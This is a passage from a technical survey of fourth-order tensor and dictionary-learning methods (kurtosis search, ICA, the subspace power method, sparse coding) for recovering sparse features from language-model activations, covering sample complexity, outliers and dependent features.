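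The remaining error comes from the same shift of the peaks as before and is of order √(m/d³) at order four, up to logarithmic factors and the ratio of the weights. For third-order tensors, a second stage removes this error by estimating all the features together and subtracting the contributions of the others before updating each one. This handles the residue problem better than deflating one feature at a time, but it requires a rough estimate of every feature.

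Their theorem does not provide a way to find the starting points. For third-order tensors with m at most a constant times d, they solve this by using singular vectors of random combinations of the tensor's slices as starting points. The required number of starts is m raised to a power that grows with (m/d)², so the method quickly becomes impractical as the dictionary gets more overcomplete.

*Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime* (2014), by the same three researchers, weakens the starting condition, again for third-order tensors with random directions and m below the order of d^1.5. An initial inner product slightly larger than √m/d is enough, and the number of steps grows only like log log d. A random start has an inner product of about 1/√d with a given feature, which is too small when m exceeds d, so the researchers start from data samples. In their application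 each sample contains one component plus noise, whereas an activation is a sum of k features. If the features are equally strong and nearly perpendicular, an activation rescaled to unit length has an inner product of about 1/√k with each one. For k = 100 that is about 0.1, compared with 0.02 for a random start in 2304 dimensions.

Ge and Ma's theorem covers a much larger part of the sphere. It applies to fourth-order tensors with equal weights whose features are independent Gaussian vectors, when m is between d^(1+ε) and d^(2−ε) for a small constant ε and d is sufficiently large. With high probability, the region where the height exceeds the average by any fixed percentage contains exactly 2m peaks, one near each feature and one near its mirror image. The region also has many saddle points, but a suitable version of gradient ascent that starts there still finds a feature in polynomial time.

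The average height is about 3mλ/d², which is the background level in the contrast calculation. A stronger version of the theorem requires the height at the starting point to exceed this average by only a constant times λ√(m/d³), but that is still more than a random start usually provides. For d = 2304 and m = 16,384, the height at a random point typically differs from the average by 2.5%, while the theorem requires an excess of 12.5% times an unspecified constant. Ge and Ma conjecture that a constant number of gradient steps of the best size would be enough to reach the required height. Their theorem does not establish whether there are spurious peaks below that threshold.

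Qu and colleagues proved a result for the whole sphere, with no condition on the starting point. They maximise the average of ⟨x, u⟩⁴ for a tight frame with Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients. The activation probability p must be between 1/m and 1/3, and the largest inner product μ between two features must be below 1/40. Given enough data, every point where the gradient vanishes is then either a saddle that the search can escape or a point whose inner product with a feature is about 0.99 or more. The result covers m up to nearly 3d as μ approaches zero.

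The bound on m is

m/d ≤ 3/(1 + 6μ + 6ξ^(3/5)μ^(2/5)),

where ξ is a constant larger than 64. With these constants, an overcomplete dictionary needs μ to be below about 0.0001, and m = 2d needs μ below 0.000004. But 2d unit vectors in d dimensions must include a pair with an inner product of at least about 1/√(2d), so the theorem reaches m = 2d only in more than 30 billion dimensions. It shows that an overcomplete landscape can be free of spurious peaks, but it gives no guarantee at the sizes of language models.

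Qu and colleagues consider their bound loose, and their experiments support this. Using the exact limit of the objective for infinite data, they found individual features from random starts with m up to about d². They suggest that either there are no spurious peaks in this range or the search avoids them, and they lean towards the first explanation. Their theorem also does not establish how often each feature turns up, so it does not guarantee that repeated runs find the whole dictionary.

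### How random starts get above the average

Wu and Zhou studied the stage that Ge and Ma's theorem doesn't cover. They ran power iteration from random starts on fourth-order tensors with random directions and equal weights, with 1,000 trials for each pair of m and d and up to 1,000 steps per trial. Power iteration almost always found a feature when m was well below d² and almost always failed when m was well above it.

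They also proved that when m is between the orders of d^1.5 and d², power iteration stays close to its starting point for a number of steps that grows like a power of d. It moves slowly because, at a random u, the many small terms ⟨aᵢ, u⟩³aᵢ in the update add up mostly to a multiple of u. Each term's component along u is ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴, which is never negative, so these components add up without canceling. The part of the sum perpendicular to u is only about 1.3√(d/m) times as long as the part along u. For d = 2304 and m = 1,048,576, each step turns u by about 3.5°. Subtracting the multiple of u and taking a larger step along what remains would turn u faster.

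Wu and Zhou found that the height increases by about 20λ/d per step. At that rate, it would pass Ge and Ma's threshold after a number of steps proportional to √(m/d). But their proof covers only a fixed number of steps as d grows, so it does not show that the height reaches the threshold. They left convergence from a random start open.

### Correcting the peaks for overlap

The subspace power method, introduced in the discussion of flattening, maximizes the squared length of the projection of uuᵀ onto the span of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ. Kileel and colleagues write this function in a form that shows how it differs from kurtosis. Let q be the list of squared inner products ⟨aᵢ, u⟩², and let G be the m×m matrix with entries ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩². When all weights are 1, the fourth cumulant is qᵀq, while the subspace method's function is qᵀG⁻¹q. The factor G⁻¹ cancels the effect of overlap between the features,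 so the function's maxima are exactly at the features and all equal 1.

The weights do not appear in this formula, so a weak feature has as high a peak as a strong one if we know T exactly. Small weights can instead make the span harder to estimate, because they can produce small eigenvalues in the flattened tensor, and errors in T then distort the corresponding directions. The method also requires the flattened tensor, which the plain kurtosis search does not need.

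Even this landscape can have spurious peaks. *Subspace power method for symmetric tensor decomposition* (2019) reports one for five features in four dimensions. Kileel and colleagues proved that when the directions are random and m is below the order of d² by logarithmic factors, every peak above a low threshold is at a feature. The result tolerates small errors in T, and Kileel and colleagues also bounded how errors grow through successive deflations.

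A second theorem needs no threshold and no randomness, but at order four it requires the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ to be at most 1 + 1/60. That eigenvalue is never smaller than m/d, so m can be at most 61d/60, which allows only very slight overcompleteness.

*Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors* (2025) extends the approach to tensors that keep their values under only some reorderings of the indices, whereas T is fully symmetric. *The Global Topology of Orthogonally Decomposable Tensor Landscapes* (2026) describes the whole landscape for perpendicular components, including how the regions around different peaks join as the height threshold drops. That result does not establish what happens between the peaks for an overcomplete dictionary.

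## What it takes to estimate fourth-order statistics

The kurtosis search and the flattening methods both start from the fourth cumulant tensor T. We estimate T by replacing each expectation in its definition with an average over n activations. The resulting error can hide a feature or create a false peak.

### How often a feature has to be active

The average of n independent values has a variance equal to that of a single value divided by n. To estimate the fourth moment of a coefficient z we average z⁴, so the variance of the estimate is

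(E[z⁸] − E[z⁴]²)/n.

The error in an estimate of a fourth moment depends on the eighth moment. Heavy tails make a feature stand out but also make its fourth moment hard to estimate.

Take a Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficient with σ = 1, and suppose for now that we can observe it directly. Its fourth moment is 3p and its eighth moment is 105p. For small p, the standard error as a fraction of the true value is about

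√(105p/n)/(3p) ≈ 3.4/√(pn).

Only pn matters, which is the expected number of activations of the feature. The table shows what one million tokens provide.

| Activation probability p | Expected activations | True excess kurtosis | Relative error of the weight | Tokens needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 297 | 3.4% | 117,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 29,997 | 34% | 11.7 million |
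| 0.000001 | 1 | about 3 million | 340% | 1.17 billion |

If the feature is active on each token with probability p = 0.000001, there is a 37% chance that it is never active in a sample of a million tokens, in which case its estimated weight is zero. If it is active exactly once, the sample kurtosis is about one million, however strong the activation was. The sample kurtosis of n values can never exceed n, so a kurtosis of three million cannot be measured from a million tokens.

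Even for more common features, the estimate depends on a small number of tokens. When the active values are Gaussian, the 4.6% of activations stronger than 2σ account for 55% of the fourth moment. A feature with p = 0.0001 has about 100 activations in a million tokens, so about five of them account for more than half of its fourth moment. Tokens from the same document are also not independent. If a feature represents a topic, its 100 activations may come from a handful of documents, which makes the error larger than the table shows.

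In superposition, the projection of the activation onto a feature's direction also contains parts of other features. If this background is roughly Gaussian, the sample excess kurtosis has a standard error of about √(24/n) for n tokens, or 0.005 for a million. In the earlier example with a background variance of 0.1, a feature with p = 0.0001 gave its projection an excess kurtosis of 0.03, which is six standard errors. A feature with p = 0.000001 would give 0.0003, far too little to detect even if we knew its direction.

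### False peaks

A search for unknown directions has the further problem that it favors directions where the error is largest. If u is the unit vector along one of the activations in the sample, x₁, then ⟨x₁, u⟩⁴ is about d², because the squared length of an activation in whitened data is about d. This one activation therefore adds about d²/n to the average.

For d = 2304 and a million activations, d²/n is 5.3. We found earlier that with k = 100, the excess kurtosis along a feature is 7.5 if there are 16,384 features and 0.24 if there are 1,048,576. With 1,048,576 features, the direction of almost any single activation would therefore look far more non-Gaussian than the direction of a real feature.

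Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, proved that maximizing sample kurtosis fails to find the features when n is too small. They study the case m = d, with independent coefficients scaled to variance 1. Each coefficient must have nonzero excess kurtosis within fixed bounds and a bounded moment of order slightly above eight. If n is below some constant times d², the sample kurtosis is off by at least 4 in some direction. The direction that maximizes the sample kurtosis is then nearly perpendicular to every feature, so a better optimizer would not help.

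The theorem keeps the bounds on kurtosis fixed as d grows, so d² describes how the required number of activations scales, not the number itself. Sparse features can need far fewer than d² activations. With m = d = 2304 and p = 0.01, each feature has an excess kurtosis of 297, and d²/n drops below 297 once n exceeds about 18,000.

### The gap between possible and efficient estimation

With unlimited computing time, the number of activations only has to grow in proportion to d. Auddy and Yuan show that an error of ε in the feature directions requires on the order of d/ε² activations, and that one estimator achieves this. It measures the fourth moment separately along a grid of up to 9^d directions (a number with 2,199 digits when d = 2304), then looks for the tensor with perpendicular features that best fits all the measurements.

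They also prove that estimators computed by polynomials of degree up to order log d fail when n is below a constant times d²/(log d)¹⁰. This is the same kind of evidence for computational hardness as Wein's result on tensor decomposition. The bound is also asymptotic. For d = 2304, d²/(log d)¹⁰ is less than one, so the bound has no practical use at that size unless its unspecified constant is very large.

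*Max vs Min* (2014) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for the same case (m = d with nonzero fourth cumulants) that uses nearly linearly many samples in d. This seems to conflict with the d² bound. An algorithm that is not a low-degree polynomial could use fewer samples than the bound requires, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference.

Auddy and Yuan give an efficient method that works with on the order of d² activations. The main difficulty is again finding a starting point. To find one, they contract an estimate of T with each of at least d² random matrices and keep the resulting d×d matrix with the largest singular value. The corresponding singular vector is close enough to a feature for the FastICA step to converge in about log d iterations.

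This only works if the estimate of T is accurate as a matrix, and the plain sample average is not. In whitened data the average of xxᵀ is the identity, but each of the d² entries in the sample version is off by about 1/√n, for a total error of about d/√n. The flattened fourth moment contains the product of this average with itself. Since the identity matrix has length √d, the product has an error of about √(d³/n). The true average is known, so subtracting the sample version and adding back the exact one reduces the error to √(d²/n).

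The final directions are more accurate than the tensor T they come from, because near a feature the FastICA step uses only the part of T along that feature. The sampling error there is about √(d/n), compared with about √(d²/n) for the whole tensor. With 53 million activations in 2304 dimensions, these are 0.0066 and 0.32. The method relies on perpendicular features throughout, so it does not carry over to more features than dimensions (m > d).

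Ordinary FastICA does much worse from a random start. Ricci and colleagues proved that, when data has one non-Gaussian direction and Gaussian noise in all the others, the first FastICA step needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find that direction, for contrast functions that grow more slowly than the fourth power. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates u after each sample, needs about d³. It needs only about d² if it uses kurtosis and averages the objective over directions some distance from u. The averaging creates a slope to follow where the objective is otherwise almost flat. For d = 2304, d⁴ is about 28 trillion, d³ is 12 billion and d² is 5.3 million.

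Estimation can be easier on real data. On patches of photographs, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA made progress with only 2d² samples, which they attribute to the strong non-Gaussianity of images. But other results suggest that some methods need many more than d² samples. *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) tested JADE, an algorithm that diagonalizes a set of matrices taken from the fourth cumulant tensor, in 30 dimensions. With 10,000 samples, about 11d², JADE's errors came close to the study's threshold for failure. The study attributes this to having too few samples, citing a rule of thumb that such methods need d⁴, or 810,000 here.

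### Guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries

Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014), in *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods*, bound the error in T when there are more features than dimensions. Their sparse model has independent coefficients, all with the same activation probability k/m, and active values whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The activations contain no noise, and any small set of feature directions must be close to perpendicular. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in T(u, u, u, u) is then at most

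k²/n + √(k⁴/(d³n))

in every direction u.

The first term has the same source as the false peaks. An activation with k features of strength 1 has a squared length of about k, so it adds k²/n to the average along its own direction. A feature's weight is only about 3k/m, so n must be larger than about km/3. The theorem accordingly requires n of order km when km is below d³, and of order k²m²/d³ when km is above it.

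For d = 2304 and k = 100, km is 1.6 million with 16,384 features and 105 million with 1,048,576. In both cases each feature is active about k² = 10,000 times in the sample. Sparsity greatly reduces the required sample size, which would be m², or 268 million, if all 16,384 features were active on every input.

These are orders of magnitude without constants, and they apply only to a search that already has a starting point near every feature. Without such starting points, Anandkumar and colleagues require m to be at most a constant multiple of d, and n to be of order m²k. For 16,384 features, that is 27 billion activations, in addition to the rapidly growing number of restarts described earlier.

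Some algorithms also need more than a small error in T(u, u, u, u). Flattening methods depend on the error in the whole flattened matrix, which can be much larger than the error along any single direction. *Contrastive independent component analysis* (2024), which uses the same authors' bound for non-sparse coefficients, notes that the total size of a fourth-order tensor can be up to d^1.5 times its largest contraction, a factor of about 110,000 in 2304 dimensions.

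The polynomial guarantee for Fourier PCA also requires bounds on the eighth moments of the coefficients. Goyal and colleagues don't give all the exponents, so we can't use the guarantee to calculate how many activations are needed. The geometry can also increase the number of samples needed. Xiao and colleagues give a planar example that needs at least 60 million.

### Storing the tensor

For large d, T has about d⁴/24 distinct entries. The table assumes four bytes per number.

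| | d = 768 | d = 2304 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct entries of T | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ (58 GB) | 1.2 × 10¹² (4.7 TB) |
| Flattened matrix, without duplicate rows and columns | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ (350 GB) | 7.1 × 10¹² (28 TB) |
| One million activations | 7.7 × 10⁸ (3 GB) | 2.3 × 10⁹ (9 GB) |

The activations take up far less space than the tensor, so it makes sense to store them instead and compute the power step directly from them, as in the kurtosis search. Anandkumar and colleagues do this with ordinary matrix operations. If the n activations are the columns of a matrix X, the product Xᵀu gives their projections onto u. We then cube each projection, multiply the resulting vector by X and divide by n. We can run many starting points in parallel. One step for 16,384 directions and a million activations in 2304 dimensions takes about 75 trillion multiplications.

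The result is exactly what we would get by building the sample tensor and contracting it, so the sampling error is the same. Repeating the step on the same activations makes the search converge to a peak of the sample tensor, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error, so the peak may be false.

Flattening methods save less memory. We can multiply the flattened matrix by a vector without storing the matrix, but we still need a basis for its column space. For 16,384 features in 2304 dimensions, that basis consists of 16,384 symmetric matrices with 2.7 million distinct entries each, or about 174 GB in total.

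### Activations with very large norms

The theorems above assume that the tails are not too heavy, and language model activations may violate that assumption. Liu and Han report that some tokens in their data have activations with unusually large norms, and cite earlier work on rare "massive activations" and on tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention.

One such token can outweigh all the others. Suppose a million activations in 2304 dimensions have variance 1 in every direction, so a typical norm is 48, and one more activation has a norm of 4,800. Its projection onto a random direction is about 100 in size, so it adds about 100⁴/1,000,000 = 100 to the estimated fourth moment, while the other million activations together contribute about 3. Along the outlier's own direction, the sample kurtosis is about 918,000. Whitening doesn't help, because rescaling a projection leaves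 its kurtosis unchanged.

If many outliers share a direction, that direction fits the description of a sparse feature, because its coefficient is almost always near zero and occasionally enormous. A fourth-order method should then report it. But its weight is so large that a small error in subtracting it can obscure the remaining features.

### What clipping and normalizing change

Clipping each coordinate at a fixed limit distorts the feature directions. If a feature along (0.6, 0.8) is active at strength 5, the activation is (3, 4). With a limit of 1 it becomes (1, 1), which is 8° away from the feature. Shrinking the whole vector to a maximum norm preserves its direction, since every coefficient shrinks by the same factor.

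Dividing every activation by its norm, as Liu and Han do, also preserves the directions, but each coefficient now depends on all the others through the norm. The normalized activations no longer follow the model with independent coefficients and positive weights. To see this, suppose they have mean zero and covariance C. Setting the last two indices of T equal and summing over them gives

E[‖x‖²xxᵀ] − (trace C)C − 2C² = −2C²,

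because ‖x‖ is always 1 and the trace of C is therefore also 1. In the independent model, the same sum is λ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + λₘaₘaₘᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues if the weights are positive. The dependence created by normalizing must supply the difference. If that extra part is the same in all directions, it lowers T(u, u, u, u) everywhere by the same amount and the peaks stay where they are. Otherwise it can move them.

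Normalizing also discards information about how strongly a feature is active. When only one feature is active and there is no noise, the result is aᵢ or −aᵢ, whatever the activation's strength.

We can instead leave the activations unchanged and use a robust estimator to average them. Auddy and Yuan use Catoni's estimator, in which the influence of a very large value of ⟨x, u⟩⁴ grows only logarithmically. It still estimates the true fourth moment, so the model stays the same, and large errors become much less likely. By contrast, the slower-growing functions that many ICA programs use in place of the fourth power do not estimate the fourth cumulant.

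No robust method can distinguish a rare feature from an outlier using one activation. Another common estimator splits the data into blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of the averages. With a million tokens in 100 blocks, a feature with p = 0.000001 is active in about one block, so it has little effect on the median. Catoni's error bound implies the same limit, because the error relative to the fourth moment of a sparse coefficient is still proportional to 1/√(pn).

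## Features that are sparse but not independent

More data and better estimators reduce the error in T, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about the coefficients. The formula for T holds only if the cross terms between coefficients vanish, which is unlikely for features of text. For example, a feature for "mentions a dog" is active almost only when a feature for "mentions an animal" is active too. This dependence changes the exact tensor and can make a kurtosis search miss a feature. Dictionary learning relies on sparsity instead of independence, but its guarantees hold only when the number of features active at once is limited.

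### Cross terms

Suppose that the sign of each coefficient is an independent coin flip, whatever the other coefficients are doing. In the expansion of T over four features, every term in which some feature appears an odd number of times then averages to zero. The terms with two features appearing twice each no longer cancel. Each pair contributes a cross term

cᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ²zⱼ²] − E[zᵢ²]E[zⱼ²].

There are six ways to place two copies of i and two of j in four positions, so

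T(u, u, u, u) = Σ λᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩⁴ + 6 Σ cᵢⱼ⟨aᵢ, u⟩²⟨aⱼ, u⟩²,

where the second sum runs over pairs with i < j. If the active values have variance 1 and their strengths are independent, cᵢⱼ is pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is the probability that both features are active. It is positive for features that fire together more often than chance and negative for features that avoid each other.

With 16,384 features there are 134 million cross terms, but some patterns of dependence are harmless. Suppose exactly k features are active every time, and every set of k is equally likely. Each pair is then active together slightly less often than if the features were independent. If the directions form a tight frame, the cross terms add up to almost the same amount, about −3k/d², in every direction. For random directions and Gaussian active values, this lowers the background from 9k/d² to 6k/d² and leaves the peaks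 in place.

Features that share a topic cause a bigger problem. Suppose 100 perpendicular features are active only within one topic, which comes up in 1% of activations. Within that topic, each feature is active half the time, with Gaussian strength, which gives it a peak of height 0.015. A direction that mixes all 100 equally would have a height of 0.00015 if the features were independent, but the cross terms raise it to 0.0075, half the height of a real feature. The peaks are still at the features, but they stand out much less.

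### A parent and its child

Suppose one feature, the child, is active only when another, the parent, is active. Suppose also that their directions are perpendicular, their strengths are independent Gaussians, and the data are whitened so that each coefficient has variance 1. The fourth moments of the two coefficients are then 3/p_parent and 3/p_child, and the average of the product of their squares is p_child/(p_parent p_child) = 1/p_parent.

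Let u be a unit vector in the plane of the two features and let s be the squared component of u along the child. The projection ⟨x, u⟩ has fourth moment

(1 − s)² × 3/p_parent + s² × 3/p_child + 6s(1 − s)/p_parent,

which simplifies to

3/p_parent + 3s²(1/p_child − 1/p_parent).

For p_parent = 0.1 and p_child = 0.01, this is 30 + 270s².

| Angle from the parent | 0° | 10° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° (the child) |
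|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth moment | 30 | 30.2 | 46.9 | 97.5 | 182 | 300 |

The fourth moment rises all the way from the parent to the child. The parent is a minimum, so a search for high kurtosis moves away from it. Ordinary ICA can still recover the parent because it requires directions to be perpendicular, and once the search has found the child, the parent's direction is the only one left in the plane. The directions in an overcomplete dictionary can't all be perpendicular, so the parent can't be found by elimination.

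The parent becomes a peak again if the child is sometimes active without it, but the peak can be very small. If the parent is active on 90% of the child's activations, the fourth moment falls from 30 at the parent to 29.97 at 6° away, then rises towards the child. A search has to start within those 6° to find the parent. If the two features were independent, the fourth moment would fall to 27.75 at 17° away.

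The search can miss both features when their strengths are constant. Suppose every active value is +1 or −1 before whitening, with p_parent = 0.1 and p_child = 0.05. The fourth moment is then 10 along the parent and 20 along the child. It peaks only in the directions 55° to either side of the parent, where it reaches 23.3, and neither direction matches a feature.

Whitening also affects which feature the search misses. Without whitening, in the Gaussian example with active values of variance 1, the fourth cumulant has peaks of 0.27 at the parent and 0.0297 at the child. The dip around the child is only 0.1% deep and 6° away, so in practice the search would miss the child.

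### How much dependence the tensor can tolerate

A kurtosis search misses the parent, but T still determines both directions in this example. The parent and child are the only pair of perpendicular directions at which the fourth moment is stationary. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove a general version of this for m = d in *Beyond independent component analysis*.

Ribot and colleagues replace independence with pairwise mean independence, which requires that knowing one coefficient does not change the expected value of any other. Coefficients with random signs satisfy this condition because their expected value stays zero whatever values the others take. At order four, the condition removes the cross terms in which one feature appears three times and another once. After whitening, each feature direction is then a stationary point of T(u, u, u, u), though not necessarily a maximum. They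 prove that T has only one perpendicular set of such stationary points exactly when the fourth cumulants of the whitened coefficients are all different. In the parent-child example these cumulants are 27 and 297, so the set is unique.

They find the directions by searching for the rotation that minimizes the sum of squares of the entries that should be zero. In a two-dimensional simulation with a million samples, they gradually increased the dependence between the sources. Their method kept recovering the sources, while FastICA, JADE and another ICA method failed once the dependence was strong enough. But the number of random starts the search needed grew roughly like 10^(d−2) with the number of dimensions d, which rules the method out for language models.

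They also tested recordings of the brain's electrical activity, reduced to five dimensions. After the best rotation any method found, the cross terms still had 54% of the total size of T, so the independent model described these data poorly. The entries that must be zero under pairwise mean independence could be reduced to 9% of the total.

The condition can't be weakened much further, because if one coefficient's mean depends on just one other coefficient, T generically no longer determines the dictionary. Non-negative features can easily violate the condition. For example, if the parent and child above take only the values 0 and 1, their correlation is 0.30, because the child can be on only when the parent is. Whitening then moves their directions about 17° away from perpendicular, so no rotation can match both. Ribot and colleagues leave the overcomplete case open.

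### Recovering features from sparsity

A sparse coefficient is exactly zero most of the time, whether or not it depends on the others. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, use this fact when m = d and there is no noise. A projection that isolates one coefficient is zero on more activations than one that mixes several. They look for such a projection with a linear program that minimizes the average of |⟨w, x⟩| over vectors w, subject to ⟨w, r⟩ = 1, where r is the sum of two activations. The constraint excludes w = 0, and different choices of r lead to different coefficients.

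The method provably works for k up to a constant times √d, with on the order of d² log² d activations. The dictionary can be any invertible matrix. The method doesn't rely on kurtosis, but the proof still assumes that the coefficients are independent.

Several algorithms for overcomplete dictionaries start by finding activations that share a feature. The inner product of two activations x and x′ is the sum of zᵢz′ⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over features i active in x and j active in x′. If every active value has size at least 1, so does the term zᵢz′ᵢ contributed by a shared feature. The other terms, of which there are at most k², are small if the dictionary is incoherent, meaning that |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| is at most μ/√d for every pair of distinct features. A large inner product therefore indicates a shared feature.

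Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, build a graph that connects two activations when their inner product is large. They pick two connected activations and collect all the activations connected to both. If almost all the pairs they test in this collection are also connected, its members probably share a single feature. The collection then varies most along that feature's direction, so its top singular vector is an estimate of aᵢ.

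The proof allows for the worst case, in which all k² unwanted terms have the same sign and add up to k²μ/√d. This sum has to stay below a constant, so k can be at most of order d^(1/4), or about 7 in 2304 dimensions. The proof also assumes that the active features are a random set of size k, so it doesn't cover parent and child features.

The estimates from clustering are only approximate. Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, refine them by alternating between estimating sparse coefficients for the current dictionary and fitting a new dictionary to those coefficients by least squares. The error at least halves in each round if k is at most of the order of d^(1/6) and the initial error in every direction is below 1/(2592k²). Starting from the clustering method lowers the limit on k to the order of d^(1/9).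 The constants are also so large that the proof needs more than 2.5 billion dimensions even for k = 1.

### Limits on co-occurrence

In *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) use a similar clustering approach with weaker assumptions about which features are active together. They point out that the overcomplete ICA guarantees require any four features to be active independently of one another. Their main theorem allows three features to be active together more often than chance, by up to a constant factor. Given which features are active, their values must be independent with mean zero.

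Random signs make the unwanted terms in an inner product partly cancel, so their sum is usually of order kμ/√d instead of k²μ/√d. This raises the limit on k to

k ≤ c min(√d/(μ log d), m^(2/5)),

for a small constant c. Bounding the co-occurrence of larger groups of features raises the exponent 2/5 to nearly 1/2.

A parent and child fire together 1/p_parent times as often as they would if they were independent. This factor is 10 if the parent fires on one activation in ten, and 100 if it fires on one in a hundred. A fixed factor of 10 is technically a constant, but if every feature has activation probability k/m, the factor is m/k, which grows with the size of the dictionary.

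A second theorem in the same paper handles stronger dependence. Pairs may fire together up to d^ε times as often as chance, and triples up to almost d^(1/4) times. The theorem does not require random signs, so it also covers non-negative coefficients. In return, k must be at most of the order of

min(m^(1/4), d^(1/4 − ε/2)/√μ).

For d = 2304, μ = 1 and ε = 0, the limit on k is about 7, ignoring the constant. If features are allowed to co-occur ten times as often as they would if independent, the limit falls to about 2. The error in the recovered directions is of order k√μ/d^(1/4 − ε/2), so the estimates are rough when k is near its limit.

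### A dictionary-learning algorithm that uses fourth moments

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, replace clustering with a calculation based on the fourth moment. Take two activations v and w and form the d×d matrix

M = E[⟨v, x⟩⟨w, x⟩xxᵀ].

This is the raw fourth-moment tensor contracted with v on one index and w on another. It is a reweighted covariance matrix, in which an activation counts heavily if it resembles both v and w. Substituting x = Az gives

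M = Σ E[zᵢ⁴]⟨aᵢ, v⟩⟨aᵢ, w⟩aᵢaᵢᵀ + cross terms.

The inner product ⟨aᵢ, v⟩ is close to feature i's coefficient in v, which is zero if the feature is inactive. The product ⟨aᵢ, v⟩⟨aᵢ, w⟩ is therefore large only for features active in both v and w. If v and w share exactly one feature, M is approximately a multiple of aᵢaᵢᵀ, and its top singular vector is approximately aᵢ.

The initialization repeats these steps:

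1. Choose two activations v and w and estimate M from a separate set of activations.
2. Check that the largest singular value of M is at least of the order of k/m and that the second is smaller by a logarithmic factor. Otherwise, discard the pair.
3. Add the top singular vector to the list, unless it is close to one already there or to the negative of one.

The algorithm stops when the list has m vectors, but it can also run without knowing m in advance. Each M has 5.3 million entries when d = 2304, far fewer than T.

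M contains cross terms even when the coefficients are independent, because the algorithm uses the raw fourth moment instead of the fourth cumulant. Arora and colleagues prove that these terms are small, and their proof requires only that pᵢⱼ is of order k²/m². Small departures from independence matter less here than in ICA, where they spoil an exact cancellation. The bound on the largest cross terms is of order k³/d², and the shared feature contributes about k/m, so the shared feature dominates when k is below about d/√m, ignoring constants and logarithms. This limit is √d when m = d, and 18 for 16,384 features in 2304 dimensions.

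After initialization, the algorithm refines the dictionary Â in rounds. In each round, it estimates the coefficients ẑ of an activation by taking its inner product with every estimated direction and setting the small values to zero. It then averages (x − Âẑ)sgn(ẑ)ᵀ over many activations and adds a multiple of this average to Â. If every initial direction is within a distance of order 1/log d of the true one, the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round until it reaches order √(k/d). A modified version makes the remaining error negligible. When it updates a direction, it first removes the component along that direction from all the other estimated directions.

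The theorem covers k up to a small constant times √d/(μ log d) and m up to a constant times d. The initialization and each round of the basic refinement need on the order of mk activations, up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm fails under strong dependence, as in the earlier example of the parent and child. Two activations that share the child also share the parent, so no pair isolates the child. If p_parent = 0.1, p_child = 0.01, the strengths are Gaussian with variance 1, and both features have coefficient 1 in v and w, then the top singular vector of M is about 4° from the parent. The initialization finds the parent and misses the child, whereas the whitened kurtosis search did the opposite.

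If another method supplied a good estimate of the child, refinement would mostly preserve it. By Arora and colleagues' formula for the expected update, the child's estimate settles near a_child − ⟨a_parent, a_child⟩a_parent, before rescaling. The estimate loses its component along the parent, which makes no difference if the two directions are perpendicular and little if they are nearly so.

### The √d barrier

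A limit of roughly √d on k appears in several of these theorems, for related reasons.

One limit on k comes from interference when reading a coefficient. The inner product ⟨aᵢ, x⟩ equals zᵢ plus up to k terms of size μ/√d. If these terms all have the same sign, they can add up to kμ/√d, which is small only for k well below √d/μ. The same limit applies even when the dictionary is known. Arora, Ge and Moitra cite a theorem of Donoho and Huo that linear programming recovers z from x when the dictionary is incoherent and k is at most √d/(2μ).

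Two activations may also share too many features. On average they share k²/m, so when m is close to d and k is far above √d, no pair isolates a single feature. A strongly overcomplete dictionary allows a larger k, because the limit is √m instead of √d. With 16,384 features and k = 100, two activations share 0.6 features on average, and about a third of pairs share exactly one. Interference is then the tighter constraint.

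For the linear program of Spielman and colleagues, the barrier comes from the algorithm. A vector w that isolates one coefficient gives an average |⟨w, x⟩| of about p. Spreading w over all the features active in r gives about 1/√d, because the contributions partly cancel. Once p exceeds 1/√d by a logarithmic factor, or equivalently k = pd exceeds √d by that factor, the spread-out w has a better objective value than the isolating one. Spielman and colleagues prove that the program then fails with high probability.

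The barrier need not apply to every method. Random sets of active features produce much less interference than the worst case, and the 2015 paper proves that thresholding then identifies the active features for k up to the order of d/log d, given good estimates of the directions. Getting those estimates is the main difficulty. In the paper's experiments, though, alternating minimization also stopped working when k was not far above √d.

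*More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) gets past the √d limit by assuming more about A. Each feature must have a large effect on a minimum number of coordinates, and the sets of coordinates that two features affect must overlap little. When a feature is active, its coordinates all rise together. The rise is hard to see in one coordinate but easier to see in the sum over a small group of them. The algorithm searches all small groups for ones whose members tend to rise together, and uses those to estimate whole columns of A.

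This works for k up to d divided by a power of log d. But trying every group takes on the order of d^(c log² d) steps for some constant c, or about 10²⁰⁰ steps for d = 2304 and c = 1. The assumption also depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating the activations can make it false. And the coefficients must be at least pairwise independent, which rules out a parent and child. The next section covers the sum-of-squares method of Barak, Kelner and Steurer, which works for k above √d without assuming this structure.

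The table leaves out constants and, in the last column, logarithmic factors. "Incoherent" means that inner products are at most μ/√d.

| Method | Dictionary | Largest k | Which features may fire together | Activations n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | m = d, invertible | √d | Independent | d² |
| Agarwal and colleagues, clustering | Overcomplete, incoherent | d^(1/4) | Random sets of k | m |
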